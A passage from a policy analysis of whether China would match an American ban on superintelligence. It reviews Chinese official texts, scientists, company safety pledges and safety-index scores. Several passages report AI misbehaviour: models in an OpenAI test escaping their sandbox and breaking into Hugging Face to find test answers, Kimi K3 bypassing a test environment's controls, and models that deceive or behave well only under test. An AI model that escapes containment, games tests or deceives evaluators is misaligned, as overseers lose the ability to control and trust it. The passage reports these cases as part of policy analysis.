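Other evidence suggests that China's lack of interest in AGI was a choice, not just a result of the chip shortage. China's previous five-year plan, for 2021 to 2025, contained little about AI, and officials drafted it before Washington imposed its main chip controls, so the lack of interest came before the shortage. This evidence is weak because hardly any government was planning for AGI then.

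A better test came when Washington allowed sales of the H200 chip to China. Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. It accepted slower progress to depend less on the United States. A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and wanted it first, would presumably have bought every chip it could. The import limits are evidence against a sprint, but a government preparing to compete for decades would also have imposed them. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes America as running sprints and China a marathon, and he does not think Beijing would slow down to calm American fears.

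Some Chinese thinkers see the frontier race as a mistake. Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets government planners, argues that Americans pursue AI the way Daoists pursued immortality, waiting for a sudden enlightenment that will turn the machine into a god. In *China's AI Strategy*, he prefers to think of Chinese AI as an experienced craftsman who gets better at one trade after another. He expects the American AI bubble to burst by 2030 and suspects that AI may keep approaching superintelligence without ever reaching it. In her introduction to his essay, Arcesati calls the American pursuit of superintelligence "a costly and risky bet with unclear returns".

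American Affairs suggests that Americans consider taking China's stated focus on spreading applied AI at face value, as a sincere bet by the Chinese state and not an excuse for being behind. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) similarly calls the story of a shared race to AGI powerful but misleading, because China's strategy prioritizes long-term development.

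Even if China's focus on applied AI is sincere, it may not be permanent. Di published his essay in September 2025, and progress since then has made his doubts about superintelligence harder to agree with. If Chinese officials are holding back because they think superintelligence is a fantasy, they will have no reason to hold back once they think it is possible. An American ban could help persuade them, because it would show that Washington thought superintelligence was near, and dangerous enough to justify giving up a large commercial advantage.

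Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in private meetings in China, and nobody he met described AI as a race. But he concluded that the Chinese, after what they call their century of humiliation, regard technological strength as the only real protection against foreign domination and are determined never to fall behind again. He does not name the people he met, and they had some reason to reassure an American visitor. If he is right, China may not want to race but would not let another country stay ahead permanently.

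### What would show that China had switched

The strongest evidence that China had begun racing to AGI would be a new official target for AGI or superintelligence, with a date, a budget and someone responsible for meeting it. Chinese officials already have all three for more ordinary goals. Replacing "explore" with a firmer verb in a speech would be much weaker evidence.

The earliest signs that China had started racing to AGI would probably involve chips. Beijing might lift its limits on imported chips, take computing capacity away from consumer services, or move from studying giant clusters to building one for a single company or laboratory. A sharp rise in spending would also be a sign, although Alibaba could triple its budget and still spend only about a third as much as the average of the four American companies. CNAS recommends that the US government develop a technically sophisticated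 way to track the inputs to AGI. This would be needed more under a ban, because American companies would have less reason to study the frontier themselves.

Secrecy would be a third sign of a race to AGI. Chinese companies still release many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be odd if China saw them as a decisive weapon. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Five-Year Plan stops companies from closing their models, and a company might do so to make more money. A government order to stop releasing models or publishing work on self-improvement would be much harder to explain commercially.

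If China is racing to AGI, premise 3 holds and a unilateral ban is at its most dangerous. Only China's shortage of chips and the difficulty of the task would still hold it back, so America would have good reason to insist on a reciprocal commitment. If China is instead focused on spreading applied AI, premise 3 fails for now. A unilateral ban would carry less immediate risk, and Beijing might agree to a matching one because it would be giving up something it wasn't urgently seeking. The commercial version of the objection would be stronger in this case, since China is working hard to sell cheap AI to the world, but a narrow ban would leave American companies free to compete.

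The fast-follower reading is harder to apply to a ban because it describes how China behaves while it has someone to follow. Without an American frontier to copy, Chinese companies might slow down, or they might find themselves ahead and decide to stay there. The statements from Alibaba and Z.AI make the second outcome plausible for at least some companies, if they could get the chips and their government allowed it.

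If China succeeds in spreading applied AI, a later switch to racing for AGI could also be more dangerous. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to apply it to gain wealth or military power. A China that had spent ten years putting AI into its factories, laboratories and ministries would be well prepared to do that. So AI Plus is evidence against premise 3, but it makes premise 5, that China could use what it built, somewhat easier to believe.

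## Read the Chinese government's official positions

Chinese officials have warned since 2023 that people could lose control of AI, and Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. But the official texts contain no call for a ban on superintelligence, a pause, or a limit on how capable a model may be. These statements are poor evidence that China would stop developing superintelligence if America did, and somewhat better evidence that it would discuss stopping.

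### How to rank Chinese sources

News reports that begin "China says" or "Beijing warns" may describe a speech by Xi or a telecoms analyst's opinion in a tabloid. It helps to know who wrote a text and where it appeared before weighing it.

| Source, from highest to lowest | Examples on AI | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches and documents of the Communist Party's Central Committee | Xi's speech of July 2026; the third plenum report of 2024 | The line that all other officials have to follow, usually in general terms |
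| The State Council, ministries and regulators | AI Plus; the internet regulator's safety frameworks | Policy within one body's area. Some of it binds companies |
| Party journals | *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal; *Hongqi Wengao*, a smaller one | Explanations of the line for officials, and occasionally new ideas |
| State media | *People's Daily*, *China Daily*, *Global Times* | Messages the Party wants to spread or is willing to print. *Global Times* is the most combative |
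| Advisers and academics | Interviews and opinion articles | Personal views, within limits the Party sets |

A high-ranking text can have little practical force. Nobody can fine a Chinese company for ignoring a sentence in one of Xi's speeches, whereas a regulator's guidelines set out what developers have to do. Both kinds of text matter to the China objection because Xi would decide whether China accepted a limit on AI, and regulators would have to enforce it.

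An authoritative publication may also print articles by much lower-ranking authors. On 1 December 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published Zhang Hongshi's *Speed Up Building a Safe and Controllable System of AI Development* (2026). Zhang runs a provincial academy of social sciences in Guangxi. The article shows what the Party is willing to print, but Zhang does not make national policy.

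Repeated wording is another clue. Officials and editors copy Xi's phrases because it is safe to do so. Zhang, for example, opens with Xi's July remarks. A striking phrase that appears only in a journal may be the writer's own opinion or a test of a new idea.

The intended audience matters too. The Foreign Ministry publishes its initiatives in English to win over other governments, while the Central Committee writes for Chinese officials. A warning to the Party's own officials is usually better evidence of what the leadership believes, because it is less likely to be meant to impress foreigners.

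Translations are also harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who promises AI *anquan* may want to stop a model from escaping its developers' control or from writing something disloyal.

### Official statements from 2023 to 2025

MIRI has collected many of the early statements in a memo. MIRI wants a global halt and chose statements that suggest China might cooperate, so the memo is a better guide to the most cooperative statements Chinese officials have made than to what they usually say.

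In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that the world had to prevent AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and make sure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". He wanted people to be able to stop AI, but he did not call for anyone to stop it. The American employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made a similar request three years later.

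In October 2023 the Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's first broad proposal on the subject. The ministry offered to support discussions at the United Nations on "an international institution to govern AI". It also encouraged countries to use AI technology to prevent AI risks, which would require more AI development. The next month China joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which called for international cooperation on AI risks but set no limits on AI.

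The Central Committee took up AI safety in July 2024 at a meeting known as the third plenum. According to an Economist article that MIRI quotes, the official report listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and called for monitoring of AI safety for the first time. The Economist took this as Xi's clearest signal yet that he shared some of the "doomers' concerns". That may be right, and the document's high rank makes it important, but officials can monitor AI as instructed without slowing it down.

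The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, was more explicit. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a safety framework that appeared under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. Its drafters wrote that they could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and then competing with people for control. Researchers who want a ban on superintelligence describe much the same danger.

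That month China also declined to sign the "Blueprint for Action", a declaration on military AI produced at a Seoul summit in which nearly 100 countries took part, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports. The declaration called for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. It was not legally binding, so China would have given up little by signing. The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately explain the decision.

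Two months after China refused to sign the Seoul text, Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Perhaps Beijing objected to the Seoul text's broader wording, or preferred to make such a promise directly to Washington. Either way, the refusal is weak evidence that China will not agree to limits on AI.

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, came closest to criticising the race itself. At Davos in January 2025 he warned against letting "this reckless competition among countries" continue, and compared the danger to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. He wanted robust rules under the United Nations but did not say what they should forbid.

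In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that countries should agree on a global framework "as soon as possible". China also proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation there. The Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published that day, repeated the call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Like the 2023 initiative, these proposals were mainly about forums for international discussion.

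The CAC released its second framework in September 2025, soon after AI Plus. The Straits Times reports that it described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The framework also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In a later commentary on the regulator's website, an expert explained that this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, including AI "breaking loose".

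The regulator's account of loss of control had therefore become more specific within a year. These were domestic texts about AI in general, not replies to an American proposal, so they are stronger evidence of the government's position than a speech at Davos. But they contained no test for deciding when a model had become too capable to build.

### Human control and speed in 2026

By January 2026 the *People's Daily* was willing to discuss superintelligence by name. In *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), one of the newspaper's commentators interviewed Zeng Yi, an AI researcher who has long warned about the danger.

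In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour, and at recovering from it. They list "operational loss of control" among the security risks, and users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These rules place a modest burden on Chinese companies. They apply to agents that companies are already selling, and a developer could follow them all and still try to build a superintelligent agent.

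Not every Party writer shared the regulator's fears. In June *Hongqi Wengao* published a set of essays titled *As AI Gets Stronger, What Do We Need More?* (2026). In one, Yang Jianlei argued that AI was a new tool of production, not mysterious "digital life" or an independent mind. He thought that both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could lead to "strategic misjudgement". He also wanted China to move from following other countries' breakthroughs to leading.

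Yang's view is hard to reconcile with the 2024 framework, which says AI might become self-aware. Depending on which text they read, someone could conclude that Beijing fears superintelligence or that it considers the idea a fantasy. Officials and Party theorists evidently had room to disagree.

In his speech at the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, as quoted by Zhang, Xi called for close attention to risks that arise within AI systems and from their use. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, so that AI would "always remain under human control". Concern about loss of control had now reached the top of China's leadership.

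Xi also wanted AI to move quickly. He compared it to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that could cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and said it should run "both fast and steadily". Two days later, *Qiushi*'s *Let the Thousand-Li Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily* (2026) explained that "stability without speed is stagnation, and speed without stability is recklessness." A long pause would be hard to reconcile with that position.

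A week after Xi's speech, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), which addressed the question of stopping more directly. It discussed an OpenAI security test in which two models escaped their isolated environment. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to look for information about the test. Zhong compared them to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

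Zhong took the danger seriously, explaining how a system with no malice could do great harm while pursuing a narrow goal, and how thousands of harmless-looking steps could add up to an outcome nobody intended. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people will completely lose control of AI, but also gave the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

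But Zhong wrote that the right response was "by no means to refuse to develop and use AI". Zhong argued that China should speed up governance while development continued, and that leading companies should proceed prudently and add safeguards. Zhong also blamed the incident on America's market-led approach and criticised Europe for holding back innovation with strict regulation, presenting China's approach as the sensible middle course. The claim that lax American policy was to blame looked weaker a month later, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the controls of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

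### What the Security Minister fears

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on AI in the CAC's journal. His ministry is China's main intelligence and secret police agency.

Chen Yixin listed six main risks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first was that AI threatened China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He said hostile people could use it to produce rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk. He also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyberattack capabilities, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, points out that he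 did not mention human extinction.

His priorities were therefore quite different from those of Western campaigners. He worried most about dangers that come from people using AI, and a superintelligence ban would not remove political rumours or today's hacking tools. His fear of American models might even strengthen the case in Beijing for catching up, since Chinese defenders would want AI that was equally good at finding software flaws.

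Chen Yixin's essay opens with a full statement of policy, which David Cowhig translates in his blog post *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition". Summarising Xi's views, he describes innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". In other words, companies should advance as fast as they can without falling below a minimum standard of safety. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) likewise presents his proposed controls as a way to keep development healthy and orderly.

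Chen Yixin, a senior official, also wants China to use its ability to mobilise resources across the whole country, and now treats such mobilisation as a normal part of AI policy. People who doubt that China has a state AGI project could still be right, because he applies mobilisation to AI in general and stresses practical applications.

Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. This gives some support to Max Tegmark's prediction that the Party would stop Chinese companies from building something that could overthrow it. But the Party would not have that reason to stop a superintelligence it expected to obey. Its decision would depend on how likely its leaders thought they were to lose control of the AI. Chen Yixin's essay suggests that at least one of them worries less about that than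 about what people would do with AI.

### How state media attacked the American slowdown

Chinese state media had not dismissed American warnings at first. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a 10 September report in the *Global Times*, a combative Party tabloid, that relayed the fears of three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The report was much the same as American coverage.

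The tone changed after Amodei published his essay on 12 September. *Global Times* attacked his plan as a "Cold War" tactic. On 14 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good global governance. Another *Global Times* article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), reports his remarks. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) presents the minister's warnings together with the dismissal of Amodei's plan.

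Headlines like that one are accurate but leave out the kind of slowdown Amodei had proposed. He wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China, while Washington tightened chip controls and cracked down on distillation. If the plan worked, China would have stayed behind. In the quoted remarks, Guo criticises fear and confrontation but does not address whether both countries should slow down on equal terms.

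Xin Qiang, who studies America at Fudan University in Shanghai, made the objection more clearly in Chen Qingrui's article. He said AI governance should not become a way to "lock in existing technological advantages". He also complained that Washington's preoccupation with China was pushing safety aside. These are reasons to reject Amodei's version of a slowdown, but Xin could, without contradicting himself, support one that treated both countries alike.

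Other commentators left less room for agreement. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* report, quotes experts who thought that Amodei's call to slow down and Mike Johnson's refusal to accept a moratorium were both ways to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said that each wanted the others to do so while it kept running.

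Ma's argument is the China objection with the countries reversed, and each side can quote the other as evidence. Neither Ma nor Johnson was describing an agreement with inspections, which would let each country check whether the other had stopped.

Ma holds no official post, and his opinion is weak evidence of what Xi would accept. State media have also published an argument for going more slowly. *China Daily*'s interview *Superintelligence development* raises the possibility that superintelligence could be "super-malevolent". The Macau Post Daily reprinted it under a headline ending "Better slow than sorry". The text carries a note that the views are not necessarily those of *China Daily*. Chinese editors can evidently publish an argument for caution, although the government has not adopted it.

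### The warning about an "intelligence explosion"

The strongest language appeared in the print edition of *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. In *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed "signs of breaking free of human constraints". Qing Yuan also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with what people expected, and could even create serious risks "that threaten human survival".

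*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest wording on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The expert commentary on the CAC's website had already mentioned human survival, so the idea was not new in official circles, but *Qiushi* put it in front of officials throughout the Party.

Some Chinese readers think "intelligence explosion" is too strong a translation of *zhineng baofa*, which could also mean a looser "intelligence burst". The difference matters because English-speaking researchers use "intelligence explosion" for runaway recursive self-improvement. The context favours the stronger translation. Earlier in the article, Qing writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution" and that existing evaluation methods cannot easily predict the agents' limits.

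There is more doubt about whether the warning represents government policy. Qing quotes Xi's July speech several times, but not for the sentence about human survival. That sentence comes after more familiar dangers, including deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. As jacquesthibs notes, readers may take it as the journal's own view, and the article does not call for slowing down. But the article appeared only days before Xi and Trump met and discussed joint guardrails, so the editors may have wanted officials to see AI risk as a proper subject for talks, though this is a guess based on the timing.

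Much of the article concerns inequality between countries. Qing cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. He objects to unilateral export controls and to small groups of countries that make rules outside the United Nations. In his view, the resulting distrust has delayed work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

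Qing's remedies are mild compared with the danger he describes. He recommends a flexible, step-by-step system of cooperation and wants governments to use AI to speed up their own responses. He concedes that negotiations on international standards can take years and that endless discussion without a decision has become common. If models are already escaping human constraints, a process that slow would be unlikely to stop them in time. Either Qing considers human extinction a remote possibility, or he sees no politically realistic way to propose anything stronger.

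### No official support for a ban, pause or limit

These texts come from every level of the Chinese system, and no official or Party writer in them proposes banning superintelligence, pausing AI development or capping model capabilities. Zhong makes the clearest statement on the subject and rejects the idea of refusing to develop AI.

Zhang's December article comes closest to a prohibition. He recommends that regulators restrict market access for high-risk applications and set red lines in a "negative list" of what companies may not do. He also wants high-risk systems to have continuous monitoring, auditable records and a human backstop. A government could put superintelligence on a negative list, and Zhang includes loss of control among the dangers, but he does not suggest that any model might be too capable to build. He proposes international cooperation only if it protects China's security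 and development interests.

Xi's phrase "always remain under human control" is the most important one to interpret, because every other official has to work within it. It sounds similar to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, but the statement requires scientists to agree on control before anyone tries to build superintelligence. Xi set control as a goal without saying who has to prove it or whether development must wait for the proof.

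Xi's principle of "human control" would therefore give Chinese leaders a strong reason to forbid superintelligence if they came to believe that nobody could control it, but would allow them to build it if their engineers assured them that a system would obey. As currently stated, the principle does not contradict premise 3 of the China objection, that China would keep trying to build superintelligence.

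The lack of an official Chinese proposal for a limit should not count too heavily against China. The American government has not proposed one either, and Trump rejected even a slowdown. A government that would accept a limit in return for enough concessions might also stay as silent as one that would never accept it, since any public offer would weaken its position in negotiations.

### Sincere concern or cheap talk

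Supporters of a treaty tend to read these statements as sincere concern that could be the basis for a deal. Their best evidence is that the domestic texts have grown more detailed. In two years the subject moved from a regulator's framework to a speech by China's leader, and *Qiushi* then wrote openly about human survival. A government that only wanted to look responsible abroad would have had less reason to explain the danger to its own officials in Chinese.

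They can also point to China's rules for agents, which Chinese companies have to follow, and to outside testing. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments, and provide for outside bodies to test and audit open models. This is much weaker than having independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic wants and China has not proposed. But audits would give regulators some of the skills and information they would need to enforce an international limit.

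Critics can reply that China has given up almost nothing by talking this way and has gained clear diplomatic benefits. The new World AI Cooperation Organisation is based in Shanghai, and *Qiushi* presents it as China's response to the needs of developing countries. China has promised those countries 5,000 training places over five years and plans to introduce a Chinese AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. Warnings about AI suit this campaign because they make China look responsible and the United States look reckless.

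The complaints about export controls serve a more immediate interest. If other governments accepted Chinese officials' argument that AI safety requires open cooperation, Washington would find it harder to justify keeping advanced chips from China. A critic could fairly suspect that Beijing wants the chips more than the safety, but the complaints don't show that its fear of losing control of AI is insincere, because China would want the controls lifted either way.

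The concern is probably real, at least among regulators and some Party theorists. Domestic texts contain too many specific warnings for diplomacy to be the whole explanation, and a Party that values political control so highly has good reason to dislike a technology that might escape it. But sincere concern does not imply a willingness to stop. Amodei is also sincerely worried about AI, but he keeps building frontier models because he does not trust his rivals to stop. Chinese leaders may reason the same way.

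The official texts offer no assurance that China would follow a unilateral ban. They are more useful to someone considering a reciprocal commitment. Chinese officials already accept that people could lose control of AI, so American negotiators would not need to convince them of that. Agreeing on terms would be harder, because a deal that froze America's lead or left the chip controls in place would face the objections that Beijing raised in September.

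A law would be the best test of how far the concern goes. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. If the eventual law barred Chinese companies from training models above some level of capability, or made them prove they could control a model before building it, China would be giving up something it values. A law that only repeated Xi's phrase about human control would leave Chinese companies as free to pursue superintelligence as they are now.

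## Weigh what Chinese scientists and companies say and do about safety

Several of China's most senior AI scientists have warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, and one of them, Andrew Yao, has signed the call for a ban. Chinese companies say much less about such dangers. The best American companies publish more about how they test for these dangers, though some other American companies do no better than the Chinese ones. So far the scientists seem to have influenced Chinese officials' writing more than the AI that Chinese companies build.

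### The scientists closest to policy

Zeng Yi, Yao and Xue Lan all help lead China's AI safety association, so an official who wants expert advice on the risk of losing control of AI may well hear from one of them.

In the interview that China Daily excerpted in February 2026, Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said it was "better to slow down a bit" than to chase quick success and risk an irreversible disaster. Developers now teach models to behave partly by having people rate their answers, and Zeng expected that method to fail with superintelligence. Because such a system would be so capable, even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic. He hoped that superintelligence might develop empathy and a moral sense of its own but did not explain how anyone would achieve this.

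Slowing down a bit falls far short of a ban. But Zeng also signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, and MIRI quotes him telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short or long term. In the February interview, he said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence. That duty would apply to China too, though his Chinese readers may have thought mainly of America.

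Yao has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In June 2025 he warned that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, and called for attention to existential risks. Deception is especially worrying because developers judge a model's safety largely by testing it, and a model that recognised a test might behave well only until it ended. Yao also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, going further than any Chinese official has.

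Xue studies science policy at Tsinghua University, and his views are closest to the government's. On 30 April 2026 he and Zeng spoke about existential risk at a public meeting that Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill. Xue's institute, I-AIIG, published his answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). He called international efforts on AI fragmented and not very effective, partly because geopolitical rivalry kept the leading countries from working together.

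Sanders asked how the United States and China could cooperate. Xue rejected the idea that they were in a race, since companies from other countries might one day overtake both. He then suggested joint work on safety standards, safety technology and procedures for emergencies, but did not suggest that either country should stop.

Xue also said that Chinese regulators act quickly, correct their mistakes later and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge might work, except when there is "clear danger to public interests". A ban would depend a lot on whether regulators considered superintelligence such a danger before anyone had built it.

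Yao wants a ban, Zeng wants more caution, and Xue wants guardrails while development continues, so China's leading scientists do not all want a ban.

### How freely Chinese scientists can speak

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* warns that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party in public and sometimes repeat messages that officials have given them. But where the leadership has not settled its view, these experts have a good deal of freedom. Most of the speeches and articles that Logogram examines were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, so they are hard to dismiss as a show for foreigners. By that test, Xue's remarks in Washington are weaker evidence than Zeng's interview with a *People's Daily* commentator.

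Logogram covers three other prominent scientists, none of whom straightforwardly supports a halt. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 pause letter. But in 2025 he said the right response was to speed up defences, not to slow down AI, just as one would build a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear. His academy has not done much safety research.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence, and he wants such machines restricted. He is also chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

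Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a rule, now popular in China, that AI's capability and safety should rise together along a 45-degree line, with neither getting ahead of the other. Taken literally, the rule would require developers to slow down whenever safety fell behind, which is close to what supporters of pacing want. In practice it does not seem to have slowed anyone down. In July 2026 Nathan Labenz found safety visibly behind capability in Chinese AI, and people in the field did not much dispute it (The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*).

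Even so, these scientists worry about losing control of AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was wrong when he told an American conference in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom. IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) reported the remark.

### Joint statements and Chinese institutions

In October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on much tougher measures at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, near Oxford. Yao convened it with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains their joint statement, which Zeng and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, also signed.

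The signatories thought AI might threaten human existence "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to set red lines that no model may cross. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross those lines. If a model crossed one, its developer would have to shut down the model and all its copies immediately. The signatories also asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

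This falls short of a ban on superintelligence, but it could work like one if no developer satisfied the regulators. It would also be very hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' practice of releasing open-weight models, because nobody can shut down every copy of such a model. The statement shows that senior scientists from both countries can agree on detailed rules, but they spoke for themselves, and neither government adopted the rules.

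The China AI Safety & Development Association, set up in 2025, could take part in such talks more formally. MIRI describes it as China's own AI safety institute. The association calls AI governance "vital to the future of humanity", and several of its leaders already accept that superintelligence could be deadly.

Some Chinese academics take superintelligence seriously but don't propose stopping it. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the 2026 Shanghai AI conference written mostly by academics at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that superintelligence is moving from science fiction into reality and poses an existential risk. It proposes "intelligent contracts" between people and machines, in which software would watch for ethical conflicts, suspend them when they arose and leave the final decision to people. The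 report doesn't propose forbidding superintelligence in any of its seven key points. Its plan also depends on superintelligence letting people suspend a dispute and settle it, which supporters of a ban doubt would happen.

### Opinion beyond the best-known scientists

It is harder to tell how many other people in China share these fears. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), AI doomsday warnings feel remote and distinctly Western to many Chinese people. The article suggests that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could simply shut it down, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. That might work against a chatbot, but not against a system that had already copied itself to computers abroad.

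Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues spent lunch comparing their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. The professor also considered *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about runaway AI, "too political" to read.

These impressions cannot show what share of Chinese researchers or citizens would support a limit on AI. Claims about what "China thinks" deserve much less weight than a survey that gives its sample and exact question. Even a good survey would need careful reading, since respondents might not want to contradict official policy. A general question about whether AI does more good than harm would also reveal little, because someone can be enthusiastic about AI in hospitals and still oppose superintelligence.

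Research output is easier to measure. Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, maintains a database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. The number rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. The Chinese papers cover many of the same problems, such as models that copy themselves or behave differently when they detect a test.

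Chinese safety researchers work mostly in universities. China lacks the independent non-profits that did much to create the field in the West, where one wealthy donor could fund a few people to work for years on an unpopular idea. Chinese researchers therefore have more to lose if they campaign against official policy.

### What companies have signed and published

In 2024, AI companies from several countries signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish plans for managing the most severe risks. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, according to Lee (2026) in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge coordinated by an industry alliance, and leading companies signed an updated version at the Shanghai conference in 2025.

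Chinese companies have not kept all their safety promises. Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments never published their risk frameworks, which Labenz considers a real failure. The Cognitive Revolution also reports that only five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed a risk framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits, but the framework does not bind companies.

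Labenz's best guess is that Chinese companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. That may well be right, but when companies don't publish their standards, outsiders can't tell a company that tests carefully from one that barely tests. Washington would need much more openness than this if it were considering a reciprocal commitment.

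American companies publish more, but they have also taken back some of their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that independent reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified levels of danger. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". An American company that publishes its safety framework and then removes the promise to pause is still more open than a Chinese company that publishes nothing, but it is not obviously more likely to pause.

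### How Chinese and American companies score

The reviewers' finding comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a panel of experts grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and openness. These are the overall results, published in December 2025, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.67 |
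| OpenAI | United States | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and UK | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | United States | D | 1.17 |
| Z.AI | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | United States | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.98 |

The three Chinese companies averaged 1.04 and the five American companies 1.87. Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of America's advantage in safety, citing Concordia AI's ratings of 47 models and tests of how easily users can bypass models' safeguards. The index partly supports him. Excluding those two companies lowers the American average to 1.45, halving the gap, and also excluding Google DeepMind lowers it to 1.14, almost closing the gap.

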